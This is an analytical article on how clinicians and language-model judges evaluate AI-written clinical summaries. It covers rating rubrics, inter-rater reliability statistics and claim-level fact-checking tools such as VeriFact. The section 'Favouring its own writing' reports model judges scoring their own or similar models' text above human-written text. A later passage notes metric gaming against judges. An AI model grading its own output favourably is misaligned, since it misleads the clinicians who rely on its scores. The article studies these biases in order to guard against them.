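Clinicians can mark every sentence of a summary as right or wrong, or read the whole summary and score it on a rubric. Marking sentences shows where each error is but takes a lot of work. Scoring with a rubric takes about ten minutes per summary, but two clinicians often disagree on the score. Published figures can overstate how well two clinicians agree, because some of them are for the average of several raters' scores, not for a single rater's.

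### Marking every sentence

Asgari and colleagues calculated their error rates by marking individual sentences. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors checked the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence in the note, and for clinically relevant sentences that the note had left out.

In the invented summary, the reviewers would fail the first of the three sentences because the diabetes it mentions is false, and pass the other two. They would also check the six sentences of the source record against the summary and find that the lung nodule is missing. The sentence about the bus journey is hard to rate because the summary includes the man's missed diuretics but not the reason he missed them, and the reviewers have to give the sentence one label. "Noncompliant" would probably pass, since he did miss doses, so the reviewers would need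 a separate question about wording to catch stigmatising language.

The notes and transcripts contained 62,589 sentences. Two doctors reviewed each one, which makes about 125,000 judgements, or 278 per note, and the researchers recruited 50 doctors to make them. Checking a chart summary would take far more work. Assuming 15 words per sentence, the median emergency chart in Wisconsin had roughly 3,900 sentences in 2022, and a reviewer would have to check that every relevant one was in the summary.

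When a senior clinician settles disagreements between the first two reviewers, each sentence gets one final label, which makes errors easy to count. But the count doesn't show how often the reviewers disagreed, and for disputed sentences it reflects only the senior clinician's opinion.

### From the PDQI-9 to the PDSQI-9

Rubrics for clinical notes are older than language models. One of them, the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), is a form for judging notes that physicians write. *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (accepted 2012, published 2017) tested it with 31 physicians on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries.

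The rater gives a note 1 to 5 points for each of nine attributes, for a total of 9 to 45: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent. Researchers soon applied the form to AI text. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, one member of the team used it to score the model's notes. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, blinded clinicians scored an ambient scribe's notes and physicians' notes on criteria taken largely from the same form.

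Clinicians using the PDQI-9 rate how closely a note matches a description of an ideal one, from "not at all" to "extremely". An accurate note, for example, is true and free of incorrect information. Raters must decide for themselves whether a note with one wrong diagnosis is somewhat accurate or not accurate at all. Even researchers find some of the wording hard to apply. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, left out "useful" because the team found its description, "the note is extremely relevant", too ambiguous.

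The PDSQI-9 adapts this form to summaries that a language model writes from several notes. Its developers kept seven attributes, dropped "up to date" and "consistent", and added one for citations and one for stigmatising language. "Synthesised", one of the seven they kept, covers whether the summary connects facts into a clinical picture or just lists them.

The more important change is that each score on the scale has its own description, called an anchor. For Accurate and Thorough, the anchors describe errors, and the table paraphrases them. An omission counts as pertinent or potentially pertinent depending on how much it could affect the care this reader gives.

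| Score | Accurate | Thorough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several major errors, with obvious falsification or fabrication | More than one pertinent omission |
| 2 | One major error of this kind | One pertinent omission and several potentially pertinent ones |
| 3 | A statement from the notes in the wrong context, such as a diagnosis more specific than the notes support | Only one pertinent omission |
| 4 | A statement linked to the wrong clinician or time, with the medical facts right | Some potentially pertinent omissions |
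| 5 | Every statement traces back to the notes | No omissions of either kind |

The rater marks stigmatising language as present or absent, first in the source notes and then in the summary, rather than scoring it on a five-point scale.

### Scoring the invented summary

To score Accurate, the rater compares each statement with the record. The man's age, the heart failure, the furosemide and the apixaban are correct. The diabetes is a major error, and one major error means a score of 2. A rater who also objects to "noncompliant" as an unsupported judgement of character might give a 1, but most would probably treat that as a wording problem.

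The "thorough" item is harder to score. Suppose the reader is the man's family doctor. Leaving out the nodule and its repeat scan is a pertinent omission, because the family doctor may have to book the scan. If the rater considers the missing bus journey only potentially pertinent, the summary falls between a 2 and a 3, since a 3 allows only the one pertinent omission and a 2 requires several potentially pertinent ones as well. But a rater could reasonably decide that the bus journey is pertinent too, because the family doctor could arrange delivery of his tablets, and two pertinent omissions make the score 1. Three careful doctors who agree on all the facts could therefore give this summary three different scores, a 1, a 2 and a 3.

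The stigma questions are easier. The rater answers no for the source, because the record explains in neutral language why the man missed his diuretics, and yes for the summary, because it calls him noncompliant. Together, these answers show that the model introduced the stigmatising language. If both answers were yes, the model might have copied the wording from the notes or added some of its own, and the rater would have to compare the texts to find out.

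On the remaining attributes the summary would get mixed results. It has no citations, but it is short, clear and in a sensible order.

These scores don't record which sentence was wrong, so they are of limited use to a developer who wants to fix the model. They also don't distinguish a summary with two major fabrications from one with ten, since both get a 1 for Accurate.

### How the researchers tested the PDSQI-9

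*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* used real notes from 200 patients, which GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7b and Llama 3-8b summarised. For some summaries, the researchers used "Anti-Rules" that told the models to make particular kinds of mistakes, so that quality would vary.

Five junior and two senior physicians rated the summaries. They first studied three example cases and practised on three more, then completed 779 evaluations, which took a median of about ten minutes each.

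Ten minutes is too short to read the median set of notes and its summary in full. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for an adult, reading both once would take nearly 14 minutes, not counting the time to answer questions. Doctors are used to skimming notes, and they can check a doubtful statement by searching for it. But a rater who skims past a fact in the notes won't notice that the summary omits it, so some of the Thorough scores may be too high.

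The scores separated the good summaries from the bad ones, which is a basic requirement for a rubric. Summaries of longer notes scored slightly lower for Succinct and Organised, as expected, with correlations of about −0.2. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.879, which means that scores for the different attributes tend to rise and fall together. This is different from Krippendorff's alpha and doesn't measure whether raters agree.

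### Why 0.867 and 0.575 describe the same ratings

The study reports two measures of agreement between the physicians, both calculated from the same ratings. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.867, which sounds high, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.575, which sounds mediocre.

An ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the summaries, with the rest coming from the raters. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) describes ten forms of it. Some apply to one rater's scores, and others to the average of several raters' scores. The PDSQI-9 figure is for an average, whereas alpha compares individual ratings with each other.

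An average is more reliable because the raters' errors partly cancel. Let $T$ be the variance that comes from real differences between summaries and $E$ the variance that each rater's errors add. For one rater, reliability is $r = T/(T+E)$. Averaging $k$ raters with independent errors shrinks $E$ to $E/k$, so the reliability of the average is

$$R = \frac{T}{T + E/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

Turned round, the formula gives the reliability of one rater from the published figure for the average:

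$$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$$

For Accurate, the ICC for the average of five raters was 0.791. One rater's reliability is then

$$r = \frac{0.791}{5 - 4 \times 0.791} \approx 0.43$$

The alpha for Accurate was 0.394, so the two measures nearly agree when both describe individual ratings. The same is true of the overall figures if the 0.867 is also an average of five raters, because one rater's reliability is then 0.57 and the alpha is 0.575. If the 0.867 is an average of all seven physicians, one rater's reliability is 0.48.

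Some of the remaining gap for Accurate may arise because some physicians score more strictly than others. The researchers chose a form of ICC that measures consistency, so a physician who always scores one point lower than the others does not lower the ICC but does lower alpha.

Koo and Li call an ICC between 0.75 and 0.9 good and anything below 0.5 poor. By that scale, the reliability of the physicians' accuracy ratings was good when five ratings were averaged but poor for a single rating. Koo and Li advise researchers to report the form of ICC that matches how people will use the instrument. For a hospital that plans to have one doctor score each summary, the relevant figure is the single-rater ICC of 0.43.

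Even 0.43 may overstate the reliability a hospital would get. The PDSQI-9 study used a form of ICC that applies only to the physicians who took part, and Koo and Li warn against extending such a result to other raters, even similar ones. The published 95% confidence interval, 0.867 to 0.868, therefore doesn't show how reliably other doctors would rate summaries.

Including deliberately bad summaries also raises reliability, because raters agree more easily when some summaries are terrible and others are fine. If the variance in the summaries' true accuracy were halved and the doctors made the same errors of judgement, one rater's reliability would fall from 0.43 to 0.27. Summaries from a single product in normal use probably differ less than the ones in this test.

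### Agreement about stigmatising language

The raters were unanimous about stigmatising language for 61% of the source notes and 87% of the summaries. The second figure looks like strong agreement, but it could arise by chance. If five raters ignored the text and each answered yes at random 3% of the time, all five would agree on

$$0.97^5 \approx 0.86$$

or 86% of summaries, nearly always because all five had said no. If they answered yes 10% of the time, they would agree on 59%. Raters with no ability to recognise stigmatising language could therefore produce both published figures.

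The real raters surely did better than that. Unanimity is also a strict test, since a single dissenter among five rules it out, so pairs of raters may have agreed much more often than 61% of the time. A kappa or an alpha would show how far their agreement exceeded chance. Without one, the rise from 61% to 87% doesn't show that stigma is easier to judge in a summary. The summaries may have contained less of it, which would have made "no" the obvious answer more often.

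### Thirty-one clinicians in Flanders

*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), a Belgian study, used a larger panel of raters. Its 31 clinicians, from three hospitals and two groups of family doctors, each rated the same 30 GPT-4o summaries. A physician had made the source letters by altering real Dutch-language letters about patients who had died.

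This design falls between marking individual sentences and scoring the whole summary. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout, such as whether a section was present, and 33 about content, such as whether the admission date was correct. If the content was wrong, they said whether information was missing, irrelevant or hallucinated. They also rated the summary overall on a four-point scale from very bad to very good.

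The clinicians judged 78% of the content items to be correct. Missing information was the most common fault (15.6%), and hallucinations were rarer (3.1%). The overall ratings followed the content scores and had no clear relationship with layout.

Agreement again differs widely by measure. The ICC for all layout and content questions was 0.945, while the median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, and the pair who agreed least had a kappa of 0.07. Deschepper attributes the gap partly to the layout questions, because nearly everyone answered yes to them, which can lower kappa.

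Averaging could explain the gap without any help from the layout questions. If the ICCs describe the average of all 31 clinicians, the same formula gives the reliability of one:

| Ratings | Published ICC | Implied ICC for one clinician | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layout and content questions | 0.945 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Content items, right or wrong | 0.908 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overall quality | 0.776 | 0.10 | – |

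I would think the match was too close to be a coincidence if kappa weren't calculated differently in the two rows.

 Even so, averaging on its own is enough to turn a kappa of 0.36 into an ICC of about 0.95.

The last row is the most worrying because, with a reliability of 0.10, one clinician's overall rating barely helps to tell a better summary from a worse one. The summaries may have been hard to rank because the same model wrote all 30 with the same instructions, and an ICC falls when the items barely differ. But a hospital that monitors one product has the same problem, since it also has to rate similar summaries.

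The clinicians also disagreed about which items were wrong. Kappa was 0.235 for hallucinations and 0.198 for missing information. They agreed least about medication, the section with the most reported hallucinations (7.8%). In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not on the discharge list, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination and others accepted it. Some of the disagreement came from the instruction to "show temporary medication". The clinicians had different ideas of what that included, so they could disagree even when the model had made no error.

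### High agreement when nearly every score is high

Another measure, Gwet's AC2, corrects for chance agreement differently and is usually higher when most scores are similar. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) calculated both AC2 and Krippendorff's alpha for the scores that five physicians gave 20 doctor-written discharge summaries on a 12-item form.

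Overall, AC2 was 0.76 and alpha was 0.45. For language and clarity, AC2 was 0.88 and alpha was 0.02. The physicians gave nearly every summary high marks for language, so their scores were similar and AC2 was high. But two scores for the same summary were hardly closer than two picked at random from all the scores, so alpha was near zero. Both figures are correct, but only alpha shows that the scores couldn't distinguish a clearly written summary from a less clear one.

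Mehri and colleagues compared AI and physician discharge summaries in the Netherlands and used only AC2 to measure agreement between reviewers. AC2 was 0.93 for the correctness of the AI summaries, whose median score was 5 out of 5. A high AC2 is to be expected with so many top scores, and it doesn't show that the reviewers would agree on which summaries contained errors.

Their comparison of AI with doctors is more reliable, because the same two clinicians scored both versions of each summary. A strict reviewer marks down both versions, so the strictness largely cancels out. Strictness varies a lot between reviewers. In Bentheim's study, the physicians' average scores for the same 20 summaries ranged from 74.8% to 87.3%. If one physician had scored the AI summaries and another the doctors' summaries, the difference in scores could have come entirely from the raters.

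### Raters, training and reporting

The number of raters a hospital needs depends on the purpose of the rating. When the PDSQI-9 is used to judge the accuracy of individual summaries, one rater has a reliability of 0.43. Two raters would raise this to 0.60, three to 0.69, and four to 0.75, where Koo and Li's "good" range begins. Reaching 0.90 would take twelve. At ten minutes per rating, four raters would need about 67 hours in total to rate 100 summaries, which is one reason researchers are trying model judges on the same rubric.

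To find out which of two products is better on average, a hospital can use fewer raters per summary and more summaries, because random errors of judgement cancel out across the summaries. Some raters are stricter than others, and adding summaries doesn't remove that difference, so the same people should rate both products. Under *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, each review needs at least two independent experts, and researchers should justify the number of experts statistically.

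There is little evidence that training raters helps, though it seems sensible. The PDSQI-9 physicians practised beforehand and reached an alpha of 0.575, compared with 0.45 for Bentheim's physicians, who had no practice session. But the two groups also used different forms on different summaries, so training may not explain the difference. The Flemish clinicians had a manual, a demonstration and a question session, but many still didn't follow the instructions for marking errors, and the researchers couldn't analyse their explanations. Practising on a few real cases and discussing every disagreement would probably expose such problems before the rating starts. In the invented case, the raters could agree in advance whether a two-hour journey to the pharmacy is pertinent to a family doctor.

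Researchers should also report each attribute separately. If a summary scores 2 for Accurate because of the false diabetes but 5 on the other seven scaled attributes, its average is still 4.6, which looks excellent. Agreement between raters can also vary by attribute. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), in which clinicians rated answers to questions about diabetes, the ICC for one rater was only 0.087 for clinical accuracy, compared with 0.324 for empathy. The paper is a good example of how to report agreement because it also gives the ICC for overall quality for both one rater (0.272) and the average of three (0.529).

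## Can a language model replace the clinician as rater?

In the most thorough test so far, a language model scored clinical summaries about as reliably as an additional physician would have, for a few cents each. The model is therefore useful for comparing products, since its errors on individual summaries partly average out. There is much less reason to let it approve a summary that no clinician will check.

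### Counting shared words

Before they used model judges, researchers mostly compared a summary's words with those of a reference summary, usually one that a doctor had written. A common score of this kind is ROUGE-1, which *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines as

$$\text{ROUGE-1} = \frac{\text{words shared with the reference}}{\text{words in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference for the invented patient reads "No history of diabetes. Admitted with heart failure." A model that drops the "no" and writes "History of diabetes. Admitted with heart failure" matches seven of the eight words and scores 0.88. The correct summary "Not diabetic. Hospitalised for cardiac failure" shares only the word "failure" and scores 0.13.

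BERTScore scores paraphrases more fairly. It represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and uses these lists to measure how similar the two texts are in meaning, so "hospitalised" counts as close to "admitted". But it would probably still give the false version a high score, since every word left in it has a near-perfect match in the reference.

ROUGE and BERTScore agree only loosely with doctors. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* reports correlations with physicians' scores of 0.33 for ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that rewards shared word order, and 0.41 for BERTScore. When GPT-4 scored the responses using the same reference answers, the correlation was 0.76. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), describes two note-writing models with nearly identical ROUGE scores.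 Human reviewers found that one contradicted itself far more often about patients' age, gender and body parts.

Word overlap works better for comparing models' average performance. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* calls such metrics poorly suited to its task, but its average ROUGE-1 scores and the experts' completeness scores place the same three of six models at the bottom, in the same order. The two measures rank the top three in opposite orders.

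### What a model judge reads and returns

A model judge can read the source record, so it doesn't need a reference summary. The prompt in *AgenticSum* contains the source, the summary and three criteria to score from 1 to 5, and the judge must return only the three numbers. This makes the results easy to collect, but a reviewer can't see why a summary scored badly.

Some judges still use a reference. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), the judge compares each summary with one written by the clinician who cared for the patient. A summary can score 5 for accuracy only if "negated findings stay negated", a rule ROUGE lacks. One clear error lowers the score to 3, and a claim that would change the patient's management lowers it to 1. But if the clinician's summary never mentioned diabetes, a judge with only that reference could miss the invented patient's false diagnosis, because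 nothing in the reference contradicts it.

Researchers can reduce random variation in a model judge's scores by running the same prompt repeatedly and taking the median, or by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If a model assigns 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 3, the weighted score is 3.6. Neither method removes a mistake that the model makes every time.

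### The test against seven physicians

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested language models as judges on the 200 summaries that physicians had already scored with the PDSQI-9. They used 160 summaries for development and kept 40 for testing. Several of the researchers work for Epic, which sells summarising software.

Each judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the specialty of the intended reader and the rubric. Some judges also received up to five examples of scored summaries. The researchers then compared the median of seven runs with the median of the seven physicians' scores.

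The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini given five examples, with an ICC of 0.818. A panel of o3-mini models, which discussed each summary before one of them set the final scores, reached 0.768. The table shows some of the other results. Its third column uses the earlier formula to convert the reliability of an average into that of a single rater, treating the judge's median and the physicians' median as the two raters.

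| Judge | Published ICC | Implied agreement between judge and physicians | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Panel of o3-mini models | 0.768 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no examples | 0.762 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Mixtral 8×22B, no examples | 0.733 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.332 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

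The third and fourth columns match closely for most judges, so the published ICCs almost certainly apply to the average of the judge's and physicians' scores. Agreement between the judge and the physicians is lower, at about 0.69 for the best judge. Mixtral's alpha is much lower than its implied agreement because Mixtral typically scored a point higher than the physicians, which lowers alpha but not this form of ICC.

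Panels can fail when their members influence one another. In one case, o3-mini working alone gave a summary 3 for organisation because one statement had the wrong time, and the physicians also gave it 3. On the panel, two copies of o3-mini gave it 5 for its clear chronological order, and the third adopted their score. Genovese and colleagues describe a panel of different models that voted without discussion and beat GPT-4 on general-knowledge questions, with a kappa of 0.906 against 0.841, but those questions have short, definite answers.

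Croxford and colleagues also had o3-mini score lists of patients' active diagnoses drawn from another hospital's notes. Its ICC was 0.710 on 31 summaries, although it had the experts' own list of the correct diagnoses.

A single run took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, compared with 10 minutes and $50 for a physician. The reliability of 0.818 came from seven runs, though, which would cost about 35 cents, still less than 1% of the cost of one physician's rating, and take two and a half minutes if done one after another.

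### How much the agreement proves

A fair comparison for the 0.69 is the agreement between one physician and the rest of the group. If medians behave roughly like averages, the reliability figures in the original PDSQI-9 study imply that agreement is between 0.61 and 0.69. By that standard, the judge does at least as well as a typical physician, which is impressive for a model from January 2025.

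The researchers also tried replacing each physician in turn with the judge, and the group's ICC did not change significantly. This is weaker evidence, because one of seven raters has little influence on the average. If the group's ICC started at 0.87, replacing one physician's scores with random ones would lower it only to about 0.79.

The deliberately bad summaries in the set raise the judge's agreement, just as they raised the physicians'. If the variance in true quality were half as large and the rating errors stayed the same, the judge's agreement would fall from 0.69 to 0.53.

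A bigger weakness is that a single ICC covers very different attributes. Its confidence interval (0.772 to 0.854) is about the width expected from 300 pairs of scores, so the researchers seem to have pooled the eight five-point attributes across the 40 test summaries. Pooling can produce high agreement even when the judge is useless.

Suppose physicians give half of the summaries 5 for comprehensibility and the rest 4, and give half 3 for synthesis and the rest 2. A judge that gave every summary 5 for comprehensibility and 3 for synthesis, without reading any of them, would have a pooled ICC of 0.94. Its scores would reflect which attribute usually scores higher, but they wouldn't distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

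The real judge clearly did more than this. GPT-4o gave one summary 5 for synthesis, with a favourable comment on how it grouped themes, but o3-mini gave it 2, as the physicians did, because the summary didn't prioritise the acute problem for an emergency physician. Croxford and colleagues don't report a separate ICC for each attribute, however, so their results don't show how well the judge scores Accurate or Thorough, the attributes that matter most for hallucinations and omissions. The physicians agreed with each other less about accuracy than they did overall.

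The results also do not validate the judge for stigmatising language. The researchers excluded that item from their comparison of scores by attribute because it has a yes-or-no answer, and reported no separate agreement figure for it. The width of the confidence interval suggests that the pooled ICC excludes it too.

The judge was also slightly lenient. Its scores usually matched the physicians' or exceeded them by one point. One point can change the kind of error a score describes. The invented summary with the false diabetes should get 2 for Accurate, and one point more would make it a 3, which the rubric defines as a statement from the notes in the wrong context, not a fabrication.

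### The same verdict for different reasons

Judges look much worse in a study of completeness. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested three models as judges of chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. They tried a three-point scale, a five-point scale based on possible harm, and a checklist specific to each question. For 540 answers, clinicians had noted what was missing and how much harm that could do. For another 1,281, clinicians had listed what a good answer should contain.

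The researchers used AUC to measure how well the judges separated complete from incomplete answers. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs were between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers, no better than choosing answers to read at random.

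Other measures made the judges look better than they were. GPT-5 Mini, the best of them, had a precision of 86% on the larger set, but 77% of the answers in that set were incomplete, so a program that flagged every answer would have had a precision of 77%. Adding examples and an instruction to look for missing information made the judges flag many more answers, which raised their recall. But the AUC barely changed, so they were hardly any better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones.

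Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions make lifting unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's advice would lengthen the answer but still omit the clinician's warning.

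The language-model judges flagged some answers that clinicians considered complete, mostly because non-essential details were missing. They also passed some incomplete answers, usually without identifying the clinician's concern at all.

These results don't transfer directly to clinical summaries. A judge rating a chatbot's answer has no source record, so it has to know what a good answer would contain, whereas a judge rating a summary can check for an omitted lung nodule in the notes. GPT-5 Mini also sorted the reasons, and two clinicians might not name the same omission either. Even the record may not be enough, since Fox and colleagues found that judges often miss omitted facts when they have the transcript.

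Other research finds that agreement depends on the criterion. Genovese and colleagues describe a test in which five models labelled 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the clinicians' label 97.6% of the time for agreement with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% for missing content. The first figure is high partly because few answers contradicted the consensus, so a model could do well by approving nearly everything. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge matched the clinicians on only some criteria, and recommends validating a judge separately for each one. Croxford's results would have been much more useful with this kind of validation.

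### Favouring its own writing

A hospital that uses the same model to write and grade summaries takes a risk, because models tend to give higher scores to text that they or similar models wrote. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries above human-written ones, even where human raters preferred the human-written text. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) lists other known biases, including higher scores for longer text and sensitivity to the order in which two answers are presented.

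Croxford and colleagues looked for self-preference and found none. They compared GPT-4o and Mixtral as judges of summaries from each source, and the two judges' ICCs with the physicians did not differ significantly. But this comparison would miss a uniform bias, because if GPT-4o had added half a point to the score of every summary it wrote, the ICC for those summaries would have stayed the same.

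They also report that GPT-4o scored its own summaries at least one point lower than Mixtral did on 55% of attributes. Since Mixtral was generally lenient, this may only show that GPT-4o is a stricter judge. A better test would be whether GPT-4o exceeds the physicians' scores by more on its own summaries than on other models'.

Using another company's model as the judge should reduce the problem but may not remove it, because two models trained on similar text may both rate diabetes as likely in a man with heart failure.

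### When the model changes

A judge's scores for the same summaries can also change when its vendor updates the model. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* mentions "uncontrolled versioning" as a drawback of closed models. Croxford's results suggest how much this could matter. With nearly the same prompt and five examples, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.698 and o3-mini 0.818, though both came from OpenAI and were released less than six months apart.

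Both models are now old, and a newer one may well be a better judge. A hospital would still have to test it, because the published figures apply to particular versions. The hospital could keep a fixed set of summaries that physicians have scored and run the judge on it after each update. If the average accuracy score the judge gives that set rises from 3.8 to 4.2, a similar rise on the ward probably comes from the change in the judge and not from better summaries.

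The summaries and notes can change too. In a lecture on evaluating clinical summaries, Chen and Liao (2026), who both worked on Croxford's study, list data shift and metric gaming among the common pitfalls. Data shift could happen if a hospital introduced a new note template that the judge had never been tested on. Metric gaming could happen if developers kept adjusting a summariser to raise the judge's scores, since the scores might rise without the summaries becoming more accurate.

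### Ranking products and clearing summaries

Like human raters, judges are better suited to comparing products than to approving individual summaries. Suppose a judge's score is typically off by one point, and one product's summaries are truly 0.3 points better than another's. If the judge sees one summary from each, it will often score the worse product higher. With 200 summaries from each, the typical random error in the difference between the averages falls to 0.1 points, small enough to detect the better product. Averaging doesn't reduce self-preference, so a judge that favours one product's model by 0.3 points will still do so after 200 summaries.

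*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports that a model judge's faithfulness scores ranked 21 competition entries in almost the same order as a score based on matching medical terms, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The paper warns that agreement on individual notes may be weaker. Both scores depended on language models, because a model had written the reference notes used for the matching. The correlation therefore doesn't show that clinicians would rank the entries the same way.

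Tracking the quality of one hospital's summaries over time is a similar use. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (Hudson, James and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained on 1,876 clinician-graded discharge summaries to replace some of the manual review. Such models can misgrade individual summaries and still detect an improvement in quality, as long as their error rate stays about the same.

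Approving a single summary is harder because the judge's errors can't average out across many summaries. Genovese and colleagues conclude that model judges should support clinicians rather than replace them. A hospital could have clinicians read the summaries that score worst, but it should also have them read a random sample of those that score well. Without that sample, it couldn't estimate how many false diagnoses the judge had missed.

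## How does software check what a summary says against the record?

Software can check a summary by splitting it into single claims, searching the record for passages about each one, and having a language model decide whether those passages support the claim. One well-tested system, VeriFact, agrees with clinicians about as often as clinicians agree with each other. But clinicians rarely agree on which claims are unsupported, so it is hard to know how well such systems find hallucinations. These systems also don't detect omissions.

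### From a summary to a score

A language model first rewrites the summary as short sentences that each state one fact. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) call this fact decomposition in *FactEHR*. A search program then looks for the passages of the record most relevant to each claim, a step called retrieval. A model judge reads the claim next to those passages and gives a verdict, and the software counts the verdicts.

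The invented patient's summary has three sentences, which contain seven claims.

| Claim in the invented summary | What the invented record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He is a 58-year-old man | The same | Supported |
| He has diabetes | No history of diabetes | Not supported |
| He is noncompliant with diuretics | Irregular use, because the pharmacy is two hours away by bus | Debatable |
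| He came in with heart failure | The same | Supported |
| He improved on intravenous furosemide | The same | Supported |
| Apixaban stopped after a nosebleed | The same | Supported |
| Apixaban is to restart on 14 March | The same | Supported |

If "noncompliant" counts as supported, the score is

$$\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} = \frac{6}{7} \approx 0.86$$

A judge with a strict rule on inference might reject "noncompliant", because the record never calls the patient that and gives a reason outside his control for the missed doses. The score would then be 5/7, or 0.71. "Supported" is probably the better verdict, because he did miss doses, and marking the claim as unsupported would lead a developer to look for an invented fact when the problem is the wording.

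The missing lung nodule doesn't affect the score, because no claim in the summary mentions it. A summary that read only "58-year-old man admitted with heart failure" would score 2/2, although it leaves out the scan and the instruction to restart apixaban. A developer who optimised for this score alone could end up with very short summaries. The score also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong age would lower the score as much as the false claim of diabetes.

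Two earlier methods were built for general text. FActScore (2023) popularised this kind of score and tested it on biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the reference. SummaC (2022) compares the sentences of a summary with those of its source, using a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A patient's record is harder to check against than a Wikipedia article because many people write it over many years and sometimes contradict each other.

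### VeriFact

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to patients' records. The system splits the summary into claims and the notes into facts. For each claim, it retrieves up to 50 facts, and a Llama model from 2024 chooses one of three labels. "Supported" means the record fully supports the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or supports only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention it. The model also writes a reason for each verdict.

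In one example, a language model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. One of the other three was that doctors had intubated him because his septic shock was getting worse, an invented cause that a clinician could easily believe. According to the notes, they had intubated him for a procedure.

To test the system, the researchers took 100 patients from a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Each patient had a brief hospital course written by a doctor, and the Llama model wrote another. The researchers split both texts into single claims and, separately, into whole sentences, which gave 13,290 statements. Twenty-five clinicians labelled them, three to each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The majority label became the reference,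 and further clinicians settled the 478 statements where all three labels differed. The current release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other judges, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models.

The table gives the results for the AI-written summaries.

| Unit | VeriFact and the majority label | Two clinicians with each other | One clinician and the majority label (implied) |
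|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% | About 94% |
| Whole sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% | About 92% |

The paper's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact is better at fact-checking than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for claims. The comparison also sets VeriFact's agreement with a majority against the agreement between two individuals, which is usually lower. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. If $A$ is the agreement between pairs, the average clinician therefore matches the majority on about

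$$\frac{1 + A}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.885}{2} \approx 0.94$$

or 94% of claims. This flatters the clinicians a little, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, VeriFact seems to be somewhat worse than a clinician at checking single claims and about as good at checking sentences. That is still impressive for a model that any hospital can run on its own computers. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) covers the version later published in *NEJM AI*, in which the best agreement was 93.2%, a small change.

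The reference labels are least certain for the claims a hospital most wants to find, those that might be hallucinations. When at least one clinician had labelled a claim from an AI-written summary "Not Supported", pairs of clinicians agreed on only 34% of those claims. If every such claim had split the three clinicians two to one, pairs would have agreed 33% of the time, so all three rarely chose that label together. Some of this disagreement is only about which label to use, since one clinician may choose "Not Supported" and another "Not Addressed" for the same fault.

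Most of VeriFact's errors concern whether the record supports a claim at all, rather than which of the two negative labels applies. When Chung and colleagues merged those labels, agreement on single claims rose only from 88.8% to 89.3%.

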